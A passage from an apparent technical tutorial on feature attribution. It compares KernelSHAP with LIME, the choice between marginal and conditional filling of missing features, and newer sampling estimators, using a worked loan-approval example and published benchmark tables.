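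In general, no kernel width makes LIME agree with KernelSHAP. In the setting of the loan example, where each mask appears once, LIME gives each member of a pair the fraction q of the interaction and each member of a trio the fraction q². Matching the Shapley values requires q = 1/2 for the pair and q ≈ 0.58 for the trio, so no single width works for a model that contains both kinds of interaction.

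LIME's scores also depend on how it draws its masks. On images, LIME with a wide kernel effectively gives all masks roughly equal weight. On text, it samples very short and nearly complete inputs more often, which brings its scores closer to the Shapley values, as the table shows for the review rule discussed earlier ("food", or both "about" and "everything").

| | "food" | "about" | "everything" | Total |
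|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (Banzhaf) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| LIME on a long text, wide kernel | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Shapley values | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |

The differences here are small, but they can be larger in other cases. In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee compared the two kernels on decision trees. On a tree that used 3 of 100 features, the choice of kernel noticeably changed the size of the scores. On a tree that used all ten of its features, it even reversed the direction of some estimated effects.

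### What the axioms settle and what they leave open

Once v is fixed, the axioms, including symmetry, uniquely determine how to divide the output among the features. Whether this is an advantage over LIME depends mainly on local accuracy. The Banzhaf value is also symmetric and consistent and gives zero to a feature that never changes the output, but its attributions do not generally add up to the correct total.

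When people share money, the shares must add up to the total because every pound has to go to someone. A probability doesn't have to be divided up, so the case for requiring a correct total is weaker. Someone who wants to know what would happen if the applicant's debt were unknown needs the drop of 0.20, not the Shapley value of 0.10. Local accuracy is useful when the task is to account for the gap between a base value and a prediction without counting anything twice.

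An average can also hide contributions with opposite signs. In one of Lundberg and Lee's examples, a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. For a patient with both symptoms, fever adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is +1. Cough also gets +1. The two values correctly add up to the score of 2, but removing either symptom would raise the score to 5. LIME with a very narrow kernel would give each symptom −3. Both methods correctly average over different comparisons, and the axioms don't determine which comparison is relevant to a user.

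Symmetry is also open to question. Without it, any weighted average over the orders has the other properties, and Fisher argues that unequal weights sometimes make sense. For example, doctors examine a painful arm before they order an X-ray. They learn a lot from the examination at that point and would learn little from it after the X-ray, but the Shapley value gives both orders the same weight.

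Fisher's main example is an invented COVID-19 assessment. The evidence is no cough, a fever and a positive swab, which together raise the estimated probability of infection from 0.10 to 0.98. The fever's contribution is about 0.07 when averaged over all six orders of the evidence. Averaging over only the two orders in which the swab comes last raises the fever's contribution to 0.10 and lowers the swab's from 0.84 to 0.83. Both sets of scores add up to the required 0.88.

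Fisher also explains why symmetry is more natural in game theory. The cost of recruiting a player can be subtracted from the gain that the players share, which makes the order of recruitment arbitrary. When the output is a probability, the cost of obtaining a feature, such as an X-ray, can't be subtracted from it. Fisher still accepts equal weights as a reasonable default for tasks such as debugging. They also seem reasonable for the bank's classifier, because it receives all three features at once and they have no real order.

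The largest gap is the value function. Lundberg and Lee's theorem holds only "for a given simplified input mapping", so the user must first decide what the model's output is when some features are unknown. Suppose a second analyst hides debt and payment history differently and finds that income alone gives a probability of 0.46 instead of 0.40, with all other values unchanged. The scores become 0.22 for income, 0.09 for debt and 0.19 for payment history. They add up to 0.50, as the first analyst's do, and both sets satisfy every axiom.

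## How KernelSHAP fills in missing features

So far, we have taken the values of v(S) in the loan example as given. Most classifiers need a value in every column, so to compute v(income), we have to choose values for debt and payment history.

### From missing values to an average output

Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the kept features, then simplify it in two steps. Below, x_S stands for the instance's values for the kept features and X_rest for the switched-off features.

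1. **Conditional filling:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. For S = {income}, this is the average approval probability among people with the applicant's income.
2. **Marginal filling:** v(S) ≈ E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. If the features are independent, income says nothing about debt or payment history, so one can draw these two from the whole population.
3. **Baseline filling:** v(S) ≈ f(x_S, E[X_rest]). If the model is also linear, one can enter the average debt and payment history and query the model once.

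Baselines other than the average are possible. Sarpong and Commey list a row of zeros and a blurred image among the common choices.

The last step can introduce a large error. Suppose a model outputs 0.90 for incomes above 50,000 and 0.10 for all others, and the reference data contain four people with incomes of 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 150,000. Their average income is 60,000, so the output at the average input is 0.90. But only one of the four earns more than 50,000, so the average output is 0.30. For an applicant who earns 70,000, marginal filling gives income a score of 0.60, while baseline filling gives it 0, even though the model uses no other feature.

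### What the library does

The SHAP library uses marginal filling. For each mask, it goes through these steps:

1. Copy the background data, a set of reference rows that the user supplies.
2. In every copied row, overwrite the columns in S with the instance's values.
3. Query the model on each of these rows.
4. Average the outputs.

Take the loan applicant, who earns 52,000. Suppose the background data have four rows and the mask keeps only income.

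| Background row (income, debt, missed payments) | Row sent to the model | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 31,000, 2,000, none | 52,000, 2,000, none | 0.70 |
| 24,000, 12,000, two | 52,000, 12,000, two | 0.15 |
| 88,000, 20,000, none | 52,000, 20,000, none | 0.50 |
| 45,000, 5,000, one | 52,000, 5,000, one | 0.25 |
| **Average, v(income)** | | **0.40** |

Debt and payment history come from the same row, so KernelSHAP preserves any correlation between them but not their correlation with income. LIME's sampler for tabular data preserves neither correlation.

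When none of the applicant's feature values are kept, the model runs on the unchanged background rows, so the base value of 0.30 is their average approval probability. When all of the applicant's values are kept, every row is identical to the applicant's, so the average is exactly 0.80.

### How the background data change the answer

Merrick and Taly (2019) show in *The Explanation Game* that a marginal Shapley value is the average of the Shapley values obtained by comparing the instance with each background row separately. An attribution therefore always describes a contrast with the chosen background rows, and it changes if the user picks different ones.

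For a linear model, a feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between the instance's value and the background mean. In the linear model used earlier to illustrate LIME's bins, every 1,000 of income added 0.002 to the approval probability, and the average income was 61,500. The applicant's income of 52,000 therefore scores −0.019. Against a background of first-time borrowers with an average income of 40,000, it scores +0.024. Both scores are correct, but a reader needs to know the background to interpret them.

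This formula doesn't use bins, so incomes of 46,000 and 69,000 get different values against the original background, −0.031 and +0.015. LIME gave both −0.015.

A small random background sample may not represent the population. Merrick and Taly use their decomposition to put confidence intervals on the scores. If a feature's score has a standard deviation of 0.20 across background rows, the standard error is 0.04 with 25 rows and 0.02 with 100.

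KernelSHAP queries the model once per background row for every mask, so a large background slows it down. The SHAP documentation suggests using the whole training set for small problems, and a single reference value or a k-means summary for larger ones. The k-means summary groups the rows into k clusters and replaces each cluster with its centre, weighted by the number of rows in the cluster.

Within each cluster, this takes the same shortcut as baseline filling. In the threshold example, two clusters with centres at 30,000 (three people) and 150,000 (one person) give the correct average output of 0.30. But if the model's threshold were 35,000, the true average would be 0.50 and the two centres would still give 0.30. A random sample of rows is noisier, but it contains only real people and doesn't have this bias.

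### Probability or log-odds

The user also chooses the scale of the scores. By default, they add up to the model's output, here a probability. With the "logit" setting, they add up to the log-odds of that probability, ln(p/(1 − p)). The library still averages the probabilities over the background rows, then converts the average to log-odds.

In the loan example, the log-odds scores are 0.89 for income, 0.46 for debt and 0.89 for payment history, almost the same proportions as the probability scores of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.20. The scale matters much more when probabilities are near 0 or 1, where it can change which feature ranks first. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 is only 0.04 in probability but 1.65 in log-odds, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.80 is 0.30 in probability but only 1.39 in log-odds.

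Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, regard the choice between the probability and log-odds scales as practical rather than mathematical. On the probability scale, some of the scores can add up to a value outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability, while people find log-odds hard to interpret.

### A feature that duplicates another

The main dispute about KernelSHAP is over its use of marginal filling in place of conditional filling. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two give the same result only if the features are independent, which they rarely are in real data.

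The simplest example has two features that are always equal and have a mean of 0. The model is f(x) = x₁, so it ignores x₂. The instance is (1, 1).

| Known features | Marginal filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | **(1, 0)** | **(0.5, 0.5)** |

The two columns differ only in the row where x₂ alone is known. There, marginal filling draws x₁ from the whole population, where its mean is 0, while conditional filling sets x₁ to 1 because x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1. This makes x₂ as informative as x₁, so the two features share the credit.

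### The case for marginal filling

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the second column is a mistake, because the model doesn't use x₂. They distinguish a real person's properties, which may be tied to one another, from the model's inputs, where anyone can set x₂ to 1 without changing x₁. Setting inputs by hand is called an intervention in the theory of causality, and averaging the model's output after doing so gives exactly the marginal v(S). On this view, Lundberg and Lee's definition was wrong and their approximation was right, so a better estimate of the conditional expectation would make KernelSHAP worse.

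The conditional scores satisfy the axiom that a feature which never changes the output gets zero, because the output in that axiom is v, not f. Under conditional filling, v rises from 0 to 1 when x₂ becomes known, so x₂ can get a nonzero score even though it never changes f. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) therefore uses a stricter axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature that never changes f, whatever the other inputs are. Marginal and baseline filling satisfy this stricter axiom, but conditional filling doesn't.

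Janzing and colleagues also compared the two ways of filling in missing features on linear models, including 1,000 small models of smartphone sensor data. They took the correct score to be the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, and marginal scores came closer to it. For a linear model, however, that quantity is the marginal Shapley value, so they assumed from the start that the marginal approach was correct.

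### The case for conditional filling

Aas and colleagues take Lundberg and Lee's definition literally. The conditional v(S) is the best guess of the model's output, in terms of squared error, for someone who knows only the features in S. A person who learns that x₂ = 1 can work out that the output is 1, so x₂ deserves credit for being informative.

The second argument is that marginal filling queries the model on inputs that can't occur. In the example, the two features are always equal, but keeping x₁ = 1 and drawing x₂ from the population produces inputs such as (1, −1). Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) object in *shapr* that a model's output on combinations absent from its training data has little practical relevance.

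A second model shows how much can depend on such inputs:

f(x) = x₁ + 5(x₁ − x₂)

On every real input the bracket is zero, so this model gives the same output as the first one. Its conditional scores are still (0.5, 0.5), but its marginal scores are (6, −5). *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues more generally that marginal and baseline filling overemphasise the model's algebra relative to the data's statistics. A defender of marginal filling can reply that the two models are different because they give different outputs for (1, 0), but whether this matters depends on whether anyone will ever enter that input.

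*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives a more realistic example, a loan dataset with one column for age and another for life stage, which follows from age. To explain the rejection of a 35-year-old, KernelSHAP copies the life stage "older" from a 63-year-old, and it gives life stage the highest score, 0.23. When *RelShap* allows only combinations that respect the link between the two columns, that score falls to zero and age ranks first.

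They also built a model that outputs 1 for people over 50 and 0 for everyone else, then adds an arbitrary bonus if age and life stage contradict each other. No real person triggers the bonus, but 31.8% of KernelSHAP's masks led to a contradiction. The larger the bonus, the more often life stage got a higher score than age. Filling in missing features from an estimate of the conditional distribution reduced the share of contradictions to 4.8%.

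Lee and colleagues designed this model to behave abnormally on exactly the inputs that KernelSHAP creates, so the test shows that the distortion is possible, not that it is common. They also found that KernelSHAP often creates impossible inputs. On real and benchmark datasets, well over half of the masks on average broke at least one dependency between columns. How much these inputs distort the scores depends on how the model responds to them.

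### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each way of filling in missing features suits a different purpose. Marginal scores are "true to the model" because they credit only the features it uses, while conditional scores share credit among correlated features and so are "true to the data". For the linear model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the instance (1, 1, 1), with standardised features and a correlation of ρ between the last two, the conditional scores are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. As ρ rises to 1, the second and third scores converge to 2.5.

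For the first purpose, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their scores and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model the marginal score measures exactly the effect of setting a feature to its average. The result still matters to a rejected applicant, who gains nothing from changing a feature that the model ignores.

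For the second purpose, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A lasso regression tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, possibly the wrong one. Conditional scores spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. But the researchers could instead train an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes, and then use marginal scores. So a scientist who wants to learn about the data can change the model instead of the explanation.

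Conditional scores can also reveal proxies. Chen and colleagues predicted mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, without body mass index. Body mass index still got a nonzero conditional score because it correlates with the features in the model. Similarly, a high score for a protected attribute that the developers left out would suggest that other features stand in for it.

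Conditional filling can mislead too. Merrick and Taly describe a hiring model for a removal company that accepts all men and rejects all women. The inputs are sex and lifting ability, and in their data all good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, conditional filling gives each feature an attribution of 0.05, which hides that the model uses only sex. Marginal filling gives sex 0.10 and lifting ability 0.

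### Still more Shapley values

Merrick and Taly's second model recommends only men who are good lifters. In their data, 90% of applicants are men and 50% are good lifters. They computed exact Shapley values for the same man using four ways of filling in the missing features.

| How the missing value is filled | Sex | Lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Marginal | 0.050 | 0.450 |
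| Each feature drawn separately | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| All values equally likely | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The model treats the two features alike, but only the last row gives them equal scores. Merrick and Taly find the unequal scores counterintuitive. Janzing and colleagues consider such scores reasonable in a similar example, because a value far from the average explains more of the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. Among these applicants, being a good lifter is less common than being male. Drawing every value with equal probability avoids the unequal scores, but it can fill the sample with unrealistic outliers.

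Sundararajan and Najmi prove a uniqueness result for baseline filling, which requires no probability distribution but does require the user to choose a baseline. They also warn that conditional scores are very sensitive to sparse data. Suppose no other row in the dataset has the applicant's exact income, debt or payment history. Conditioning on an exact match for any of these features then leaves only the applicant's own row, so every v(S) except v(none) equals 0.80. Each feature gets a third of the 0.50 difference, or 0.167, however the model uses the features.

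*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Sijben and colleagues, 2020) applies interventions to the features in the world rather than to the model's inputs. In the earlier example, f(x) = x₁, if x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also makes x₁ equal to 1, and the scores are (0.5, 0.5). If a third factor causes both features, setting x₂ leaves x₁ at its mean of 0, and the scores are (1, 0). This gives users a reason to choose one way of filling in features over the other in each case, but they have to know the causal structure.

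Reporting correlated features as a group sometimes avoids the choice between conditional and marginal filling. In the example with x₁ and x₂, both fillings give the pair a total of 1. This works only if the group is independent of the other features. Aas and colleagues sorted 28 features of bank customers into twelve groups to explain predictions of mortgage default. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk the most under conditional filling and lowered it the most under marginal filling.

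### Estimating the conditional distribution

Marginal filling only requires copying rows. Conditional filling needs the distribution of the missing features given the kept ones, for every mask, and someone has to estimate it from data. Aas and colleagues propose several ways:

- **Gaussian.** Assume that the features jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution, for which the conditional distributions have a simple formula. If income and debt have a correlation of 0.6 and the applicant's income is one standard deviation above average, debt comes from a bell curve centred 0.6 standard deviations above average, with a spread of 0.8.
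- **Copula.** Convert each column to a bell curve, draw values as above and convert them back. The columns keep their own shapes, such as the long upper tail of incomes.
- **Empirical.** Use real rows, but give more weight to those that resemble the instance in the kept features.

The empirical method gives closer background rows more weight, using exp(−D²/(2σ²)), where D measures distance in the kept features. In the example of four background rows above, if the standard deviation of income is 25,000 and σ is 0.5, the person who earns 45,000 gets 71% of the weight, and v(income) falls from 0.40 to 0.34. With σ = 0.1, the fixed value that Aas and colleagues tested, that person gets nearly all the weight and v(income) is 0.25. With a very large σ, the method approaches marginal filling. σ works much like LIME's kernel width, except that it controls which rows fill in the missing features.

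Aas and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data, where they could calculate the true conditional Shapley values. The hardest test used a tree-based model and ten correlated features with skewed distributions.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Marginal filling (original KernelSHAP) | 1.182 |
| Copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Empirical | 0.307 |
| Empirical for up to three kept features, Gaussian for more | 0.199 |

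The combination does best because the empirical method on its own finds too few rows that resemble the instance in many features at once. With a fixed σ, the combination takes no longer than the original KernelSHAP, but tuning σ to the data takes much longer.

These errors measure distance from the conditional values, so they don't count against KernelSHAP for anyone who thinks the marginal values are the right ones. But they do show that KernelSHAP is a poor estimator of the values Lundberg and Lee defined. Even in a test with three features and a linear model, it did worse than every alternative once the correlations exceeded 0.05.

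The shapr software offers these methods and several newer ones. One fits a decision tree for each mask to predict the missing features from the kept ones, then draws values from the training rows in the same leaf as the instance. Another trains a single neural network, a variational autoencoder, to fill in the missing features for all masks.

Two other methods train a regression model to predict the classifier's output from the kept features, instead of drawing values for the missing ones. The model's prediction for the instance serves as v(S). The first method trains a separate model for every mask, which means 1,022 models for ten features, and the second trains a single model that also takes the mask as an input.

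With real data nobody knows the true values, so shapr ranks the methods by a criterion from *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020). The criterion is the average squared difference between the estimated v(S) and the model's output for the full input. The true conditional expectation minimises this difference, so a lower value means a better estimate of v. The criterion doesn't measure how far even the best method is from the truth, and errors in v may cancel out in the Shapley values. It also favours conditional over marginal filling by construction.

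In one of Jullum and colleagues' examples, a model predicts daily bike rentals from seven features. The tree method explained 146 predictions in 9.8 seconds, using 40 of the 128 possible masks and four parallel processes.

Training a strong model for every mask used to take too long. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) avoid this training by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial tables. TabPFN takes the training rows as part of its input and predicts directly from them, so it doesn't need retraining for each new mask.

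On simulated data with eight features, TabPFN was the most accurate regression method. Methods that assume a Gaussian or similar distribution were even more accurate, but the data were Gaussian, and these methods became markedly less accurate when Olsen and Christensen changed the distribution. Across all their tests, TabPFN was usually the best method. When it wasn't, mainly for models whose output changes in steps, it was only slightly worse than the tree-based methods and took a fraction of the time. All these tests used few enough features for Olsen and Christensen to evaluate every mask.

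## Estimating KernelSHAP with a limited number of model calls

Exact Shapley values require v(S) for all 2^d sets of features, and with marginal filling, each v(S) takes one model evaluation per background row. A model with 30 features has about 1.07 billion sets, so with 100 background rows, explaining one prediction exactly would take about 107 billion model evaluations.

KernelSHAP runs its regression on a sample of masks. The default in the SHAP documentation is 2d + 2,048 masks for d features, or 2,108 masks for 30 features. With 100 background rows, one explanation requires about 210,800 model evaluations. This takes three and a half minutes at a thousandth of a second per evaluation, or almost six hours at a tenth of a second.

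With up to 11 features, the default budget covers every mask. With 30, it covers about two in a million, so the scores are estimates and vary slightly between runs, as with LIME.

### How the library spends its budget

The library makes two refinements to purely random sampling, which appear in steps 2 and 3 below. Musco and Witter (2024) describe them in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*.

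1. **Query the two fixed masks.** The empty and the full mask supply the constraints that make the scores add up.
2. **Enumerate the extreme sizes.** The library starts with the masks that keep one feature or all but one, and works inwards. If the Shapley kernel would assign a size at least as many samples as it has masks, the library queries all of them.
3. **Sample the rest.** It draws the remaining masks at random with probabilities that follow the kernel, and adds the complement of each mask, which keeps exactly the features that the first one switches off.
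4. **Select features.** This step is optional and uses the lasso.
5. **Solve the regression.**

With 30 features, 60 masks keep either 1 or 29 of them. In proportion to kernel weight, these masks would get about 550 of the 2,108 samples, more than enough to cover them, so the library evaluates all 60. Another 870 masks keep either 2 or 28 features. They would get only about 375 of the remaining samples, too few to cover them, so the library draws masks at random from these and the other remaining sizes.

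When masks are drawn with probability proportional to their kernel weights, the fit gives each randomly drawn mask equal weight, because masks with higher kernel weights already appear more often.

The lasso step can change an explanation more than the sampling does. Since version 0.47.0, the default setting keeps only ten features, so in a model with 30 features, 20 get a score of zero. The scores must still add up to the same total, so the contributions of the other 20 are redistributed among the ten selected features. If all 30 features had a Shapley value of 0.01, the ten reported scores would average 0.03. A user who wants a score for every feature has to change the setting, for example to "num_features(30)".

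Before that version, the default applied the lasso only when the sample covered less than 20% of all masks, and it chose the number of features with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a better fit but penalizes each added feature. Different versions of the library can therefore list different numbers of features for the same prediction.

The lasso is useful when few features matter, because there are then fewer coefficients to estimate from the same masks. Lundberg and Lee used it in their 2017 comparison of KernelSHAP, LIME and the older sampling method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko. They explained one prediction from each of two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used 3 of 100. For one feature in each tree, they repeated the estimate 200 times at each number of model calls. KernelSHAP's estimates converged on the Shapley value after fewer calls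 than the older method's, while LIME's converged on different values. This is limited evidence because it covers only two features, and later comparisons are much broader.

### How large the sampling error is

The regression's solution depends on two kinds of averages over masks. The first is how often two features are on together, which does not depend on the model and has an exact formula. The second is how high the model's output is when a given feature is on, which requires model calls. KernelSHAP estimates both from its sample. Covert and Lee derived a variant that uses the exact formula for the first and estimates only the second.

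Covert and Lee's variant of KernelSHAP is unbiased, so its estimates are correct on average over many runs. They could not prove this for the original. In 250 runs on a prediction from census data, however, the original's bias was negligible, and nearly all the error of both methods was random variation. The unbiased variant varied far more, so it needed 24 to 36 times as many samples to match the original's accuracy on three datasets, and almost 1,300 times as many on a fourth, about German credit applicants.

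*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the main part of the error that explains why using an exact value makes the estimate worse. This part depends on the probabilities with which the method draws masks and on the gap between the model and a surrogate. KernelSHAP's surrogate is its linear fit, so only what the fit misses causes noise. The unbiased variant in effect uses a surrogate that is zero everywhere, so the model's whole output contributes noise. If the outputs are around 0.5 and the linear fit is typically off by 0.05, the unbiased variant has about ten times as much noise and needs about a hundred times as many samples to match KernelSHAP's accuracy.

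If the model's output is exactly a sum of separate feature effects, KernelSHAP has no error once the sampled masks determine the coefficients. Mayer and Wüthrich point out that a random sample sometimes fails to determine them, for instance when it contains only one mask, repeated. The estimate is then not unique, so strictly speaking KernelSHAP can't be called unbiased.

They also proved that KernelSHAP's errors are asymptotically normal. As the number of samples n grows, the errors follow a bell curve whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and a user can estimate the width from the masks already queried. They tested the result on an artificial function of four features,

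v(z) = exp(−0.5z₁ + 0.1z₂ + 0.8z₃ − 0.2z₄) − 1

whose exact Shapley values are −0.603, 0.119, 0.945 and −0.240. They ran KernelSHAP 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes, from 256 to 65,536. The formula matched the observed spread even at 256. Four features have only 14 masks besides the empty and the full one, so nobody would need to sample them in practice. The test supports the formula but doesn't show how many samples a model with 50 features needs before the formula becomes reliable.

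Covert and Lee estimate the error more simply, without additional model calls, by computing a separate estimate from each small batch of samples while KernelSHAP runs. If the estimates from batches of 200 have a standard deviation of 0.02, the estimate from all 2,000 samples has a standard error of about 0.02/√10 ≈ 0.006.

Sampling can stop when the largest standard error among the features falls below a chosen share, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Because the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the number of samples needed can be forecast during the run. For example, if the largest standard error is 0.006 after 1,000 samples and the gap is 0.20, the target is 0.002. Reducing the error to a third takes nine times as many samples, so the run needs about 9,000 in total. In tests, such forecasts were somewhat too high early in a run and became more accurate as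 it went on.

The rule keeps the errors small relative to the range of scores, but as with LIME, the order of two nearly equal scores can remain uncertain.

### Querying each mask with its complement

With paired sampling, KernelSHAP also queries the complement of each mask it draws. This small change has a large effect on the estimates. Suppose we could query only two masks in the loan example, besides the empty and the full one, and drew income alone and debt alone, without pairing. The model outputs 0.40 and 0.30 for these masks, and 0.30 with nothing known. The regression gives income 0.10, debt 0, and payment history the remaining 0.40 of the 0.50 total. The correct scores are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.20.

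Adding the two complements corrects all three scores:

| Pair | What the feature adds first | What it adds last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and (B, C) | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.20 for income |
| B and (A, C) | 0.30 − 0.30 = 0 | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 | 0.10 for debt |

Payment history gets the remaining 0.20. The mask with income alone leaves out the interaction between income and debt, and its complement counts it in full. Their average includes half of the interaction, as the Shapley value does.

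Mayer and Wüthrich proved that if features interact at most in pairs, any d − 1 linearly independent masks, together with their complements, yield the exact Shapley values. With 30 features, this takes 60 masks, including the empty and full ones, instead of about a billion. If two such sets of paired masks give different scores, the model must therefore contain interactions among three or more features.

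With such interactions, estimates from sampled pairs are no longer exact. In the earlier model that outputs 1 only if all three features are on, each Shapley value is 1/3, but the pairs A/BC and B/AC give A and B 1/2 each and C 0. Adding the third pair, C/AB, brings all three estimates to 1/3, but with many features a sample never contains all the pairs.

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved in *PolySHAP* that paired KernelSHAP gives the same scores as a regression with an extra term for every pair of features, provided there are enough masks to fit the larger regression. With 30 features, that regression has 465 coefficients instead of 30. Paired KernelSHAP gets the benefit of the 435 extra terms without fitting them.

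*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* gives the general reason paired sampling helps. In the Shapley formula, the outputs of a mask and its complement have weights of equal size and opposite sign, so only the difference between the two outputs affects the scores. If v(A) and v(B, C) both rose by 0.05 in the loan example, no score would change. Any function of masks splits into an odd part, which contains these differences, and an even part, which is the same for a mask and its complement. The Shapley values depend only on the odd part. Paired sampling makes the regression fit the two parts separately, so the even part can't distort the scores.

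In Covert and Lee's tests, KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples without pairing as with it, and about nine times on average. Pairing is not guaranteed to help, because half of the queries are no longer independent draws, and for some models the loss of variety could outweigh the gain. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* mentions this risk, but unpaired sampling did worse on every dataset in its tests.

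### Drawing better masks

KernelSHAP samples masks with probabilities that match their weights in the regression, but this is not the best choice. With 30 features, it draws masks that keep one feature almost eight times as often as masks that keep 15. Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP draws each number of kept features equally often, picks a random mask of that size, and adjusts the regression weights to account for this sampling.

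The name comes from the leverage score, a standard measure in regression of how strongly one row of data can affect the fitted coefficients. Computing these scores normally means going through all the rows, and here there are a billion. Musco and Witter showed that the score of a mask with s features on is 1/C(d, s). The scores of the masks of each size therefore add up to 1, so sampling by leverage means sampling sizes uniformly.

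This allowed Musco and Witter to prove a guarantee that KernelSHAP lacked at the time. With on the order of d log d + d/ε masks, the weighted squared error of the estimated surrogate is, with high probability, at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible one. The number of masks grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The bound on the error of the scores depends on the model, since it grows with the part of the output that the best linear surrogate misses. Later work, which they cite, proved guarantees for KernelSHAP as well.

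The table compares the methods on models whose Shapley values can be calculated exactly, using ten masks per feature. It gives the typical error as a percentage of the size of the scores (the square root of the average relative squared error).

| Dataset | KernelSHAP, plain random sampling | KernelSHAP in the library | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices in California | 17% | 5.5% | 1.6% |
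| Income (Adult) | 24% | 10% | 6.4% |
| Health survey (NHANES) | 23% | 8.4% | 7.1% |
| Crime rates (Communities) | 34% | 15% | 12% |

Most of the improvement comes from pairing and enumeration, which the library already implements. Leverage SHAP improves the estimates further, by a large amount for the house prices and a modest amount for the two datasets with the most features.

### Fitting a richer surrogate

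The error comes from the difference between the model and the surrogate, so a surrogate that fits the model more closely should give more accurate scores from the same masks. The surrogate's own Shapley values must also be easy to compute.

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) presents RegressionMSR, which fits an ensemble of decision trees to the sampled outputs and computes the trees' Shapley values exactly. It then estimates the Shapley values of the remaining differences between the model and the trees, and adds them to the trees' values. If debt's Shapley value is 0.08 for the trees and an estimated 0.02 for the differences, the final estimate is 0.10. To keep the estimate unbiased, the method splits the masks into ten parts and corrects each ensemble on the part it was not trained on.

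With 40 masks per feature, RegressionMSR's typical error over eight datasets was 1.2% of the size of the scores, compared with 2.1% for Leverage SHAP and 3.0% for the library's KernelSHAP. With few model calls, RegressionMSR's trees fit poorly and KernelSHAP does better. The comparison also favours RegressionMSR on the larger datasets, because the model being explained there was a random forest, which trees can imitate well.

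Fumagalli and colleagues' PolySHAP adds interaction terms to the regression, then divides each term's coefficient equally among its features. In the loan example, the coefficients would be 0.10 for income, 0.20 for payment history and 0.20 for income and debt together. Income would keep its own 0.10 and get half of the coefficient it shares with debt, for a total of 0.20.

Since paired KernelSHAP already accounts for two-way terms, PolySHAP improves on it only when it includes interactions of three or more features. With 30 features, a regression with all terms up to the third order has 4,525 coefficients, more than twice the number of masks in the library's default budget.

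*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* introduces OddSHAP, which keeps only the terms that matter. OddSHAP first fits trees to the outputs and uses them to find the strongest interactions. It then runs a regression with these terms, written so that each is either purely odd or purely even, and leaves out the even ones. By default, it allows one coefficient for every ten masks.

The same paper compares eleven estimators at roughly 100 masks per feature. The table lists their mean squared errors, scaled so that Leverage SHAP's error is 1 for each model, and lower is better. The text and image models are neural networks, and the others are tree ensembles.

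| Estimator | Text (14 features) | Image (16) | Cancer (30) | Health survey (79) | Crime (101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 8.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Leverage SHAP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PolySHAP, third order | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | – | – |
| RegressionMSR | 0.40 | 0.29 | 9.4 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| OddSHAP | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

OddSHAP has the best average rank, but RegressionMSR does better on both neural networks. On the cancer data, RegressionMSR is far worse than the simpler Leverage SHAP, even though the model there consists of trees. PolySHAP's results here seem unremarkable, but on a dataset of property prices with 15 features, its error was about a thousandth of Leverage SHAP's.

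Another estimator in the comparison, FFD-RD, uses a fixed set of masks and assumes that interactions involve at most four features. It beat OddSHAP on most of the tree models. On the text network, its error was about 20 times that of Leverage SHAP, because larger interactions occur in neural networks. An estimator that does well on trees can therefore fail on a network, and most benchmarks rely on trees because their exact Shapley values are quick to compute.

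All these methods fix the rule for choosing masks before they see any output. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) chooses masks as it goes. Its surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the output for every mask and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. At each step, the method queries the pair of masks expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. The scores come with error estimates, which are reliable only to the extent that the Gaussian process suits the classifier.

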